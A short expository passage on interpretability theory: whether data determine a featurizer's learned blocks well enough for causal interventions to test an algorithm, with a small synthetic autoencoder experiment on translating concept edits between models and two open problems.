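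If researchers could prove that the data determine a featurizer's blocks up to changes in this class, an algorithm confirmed with one such featurizer would also hold for any other. The interventions would also be a real test of the algorithm, because the blocks would not be chosen to make them succeed, whereas unrestricted maps can be chosen to match any algorithm. Roeder and colleagues' theorem is not enough for this, because it leaves a general linear map undetermined, and such a map can mix blocks. Joshi and colleagues' theorem leaves only order and scale undetermined, and changes to those are within the class.

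*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* includes a small test on artificial data with two blocks of two factors each. The researchers trained a reference autoencoder and ten others, of which they kept the four that reconstructed the data well. They used labeled examples to work out how to change one concept in the reference autoencoder, then translated that change into the other four. The normalized squared error against the correct result was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data.

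The theorem takes the blocks, the algorithm and the match between them as given. Two open problems are finding blocks and algorithms that are provably determined by data, and testing the approach on real networks.
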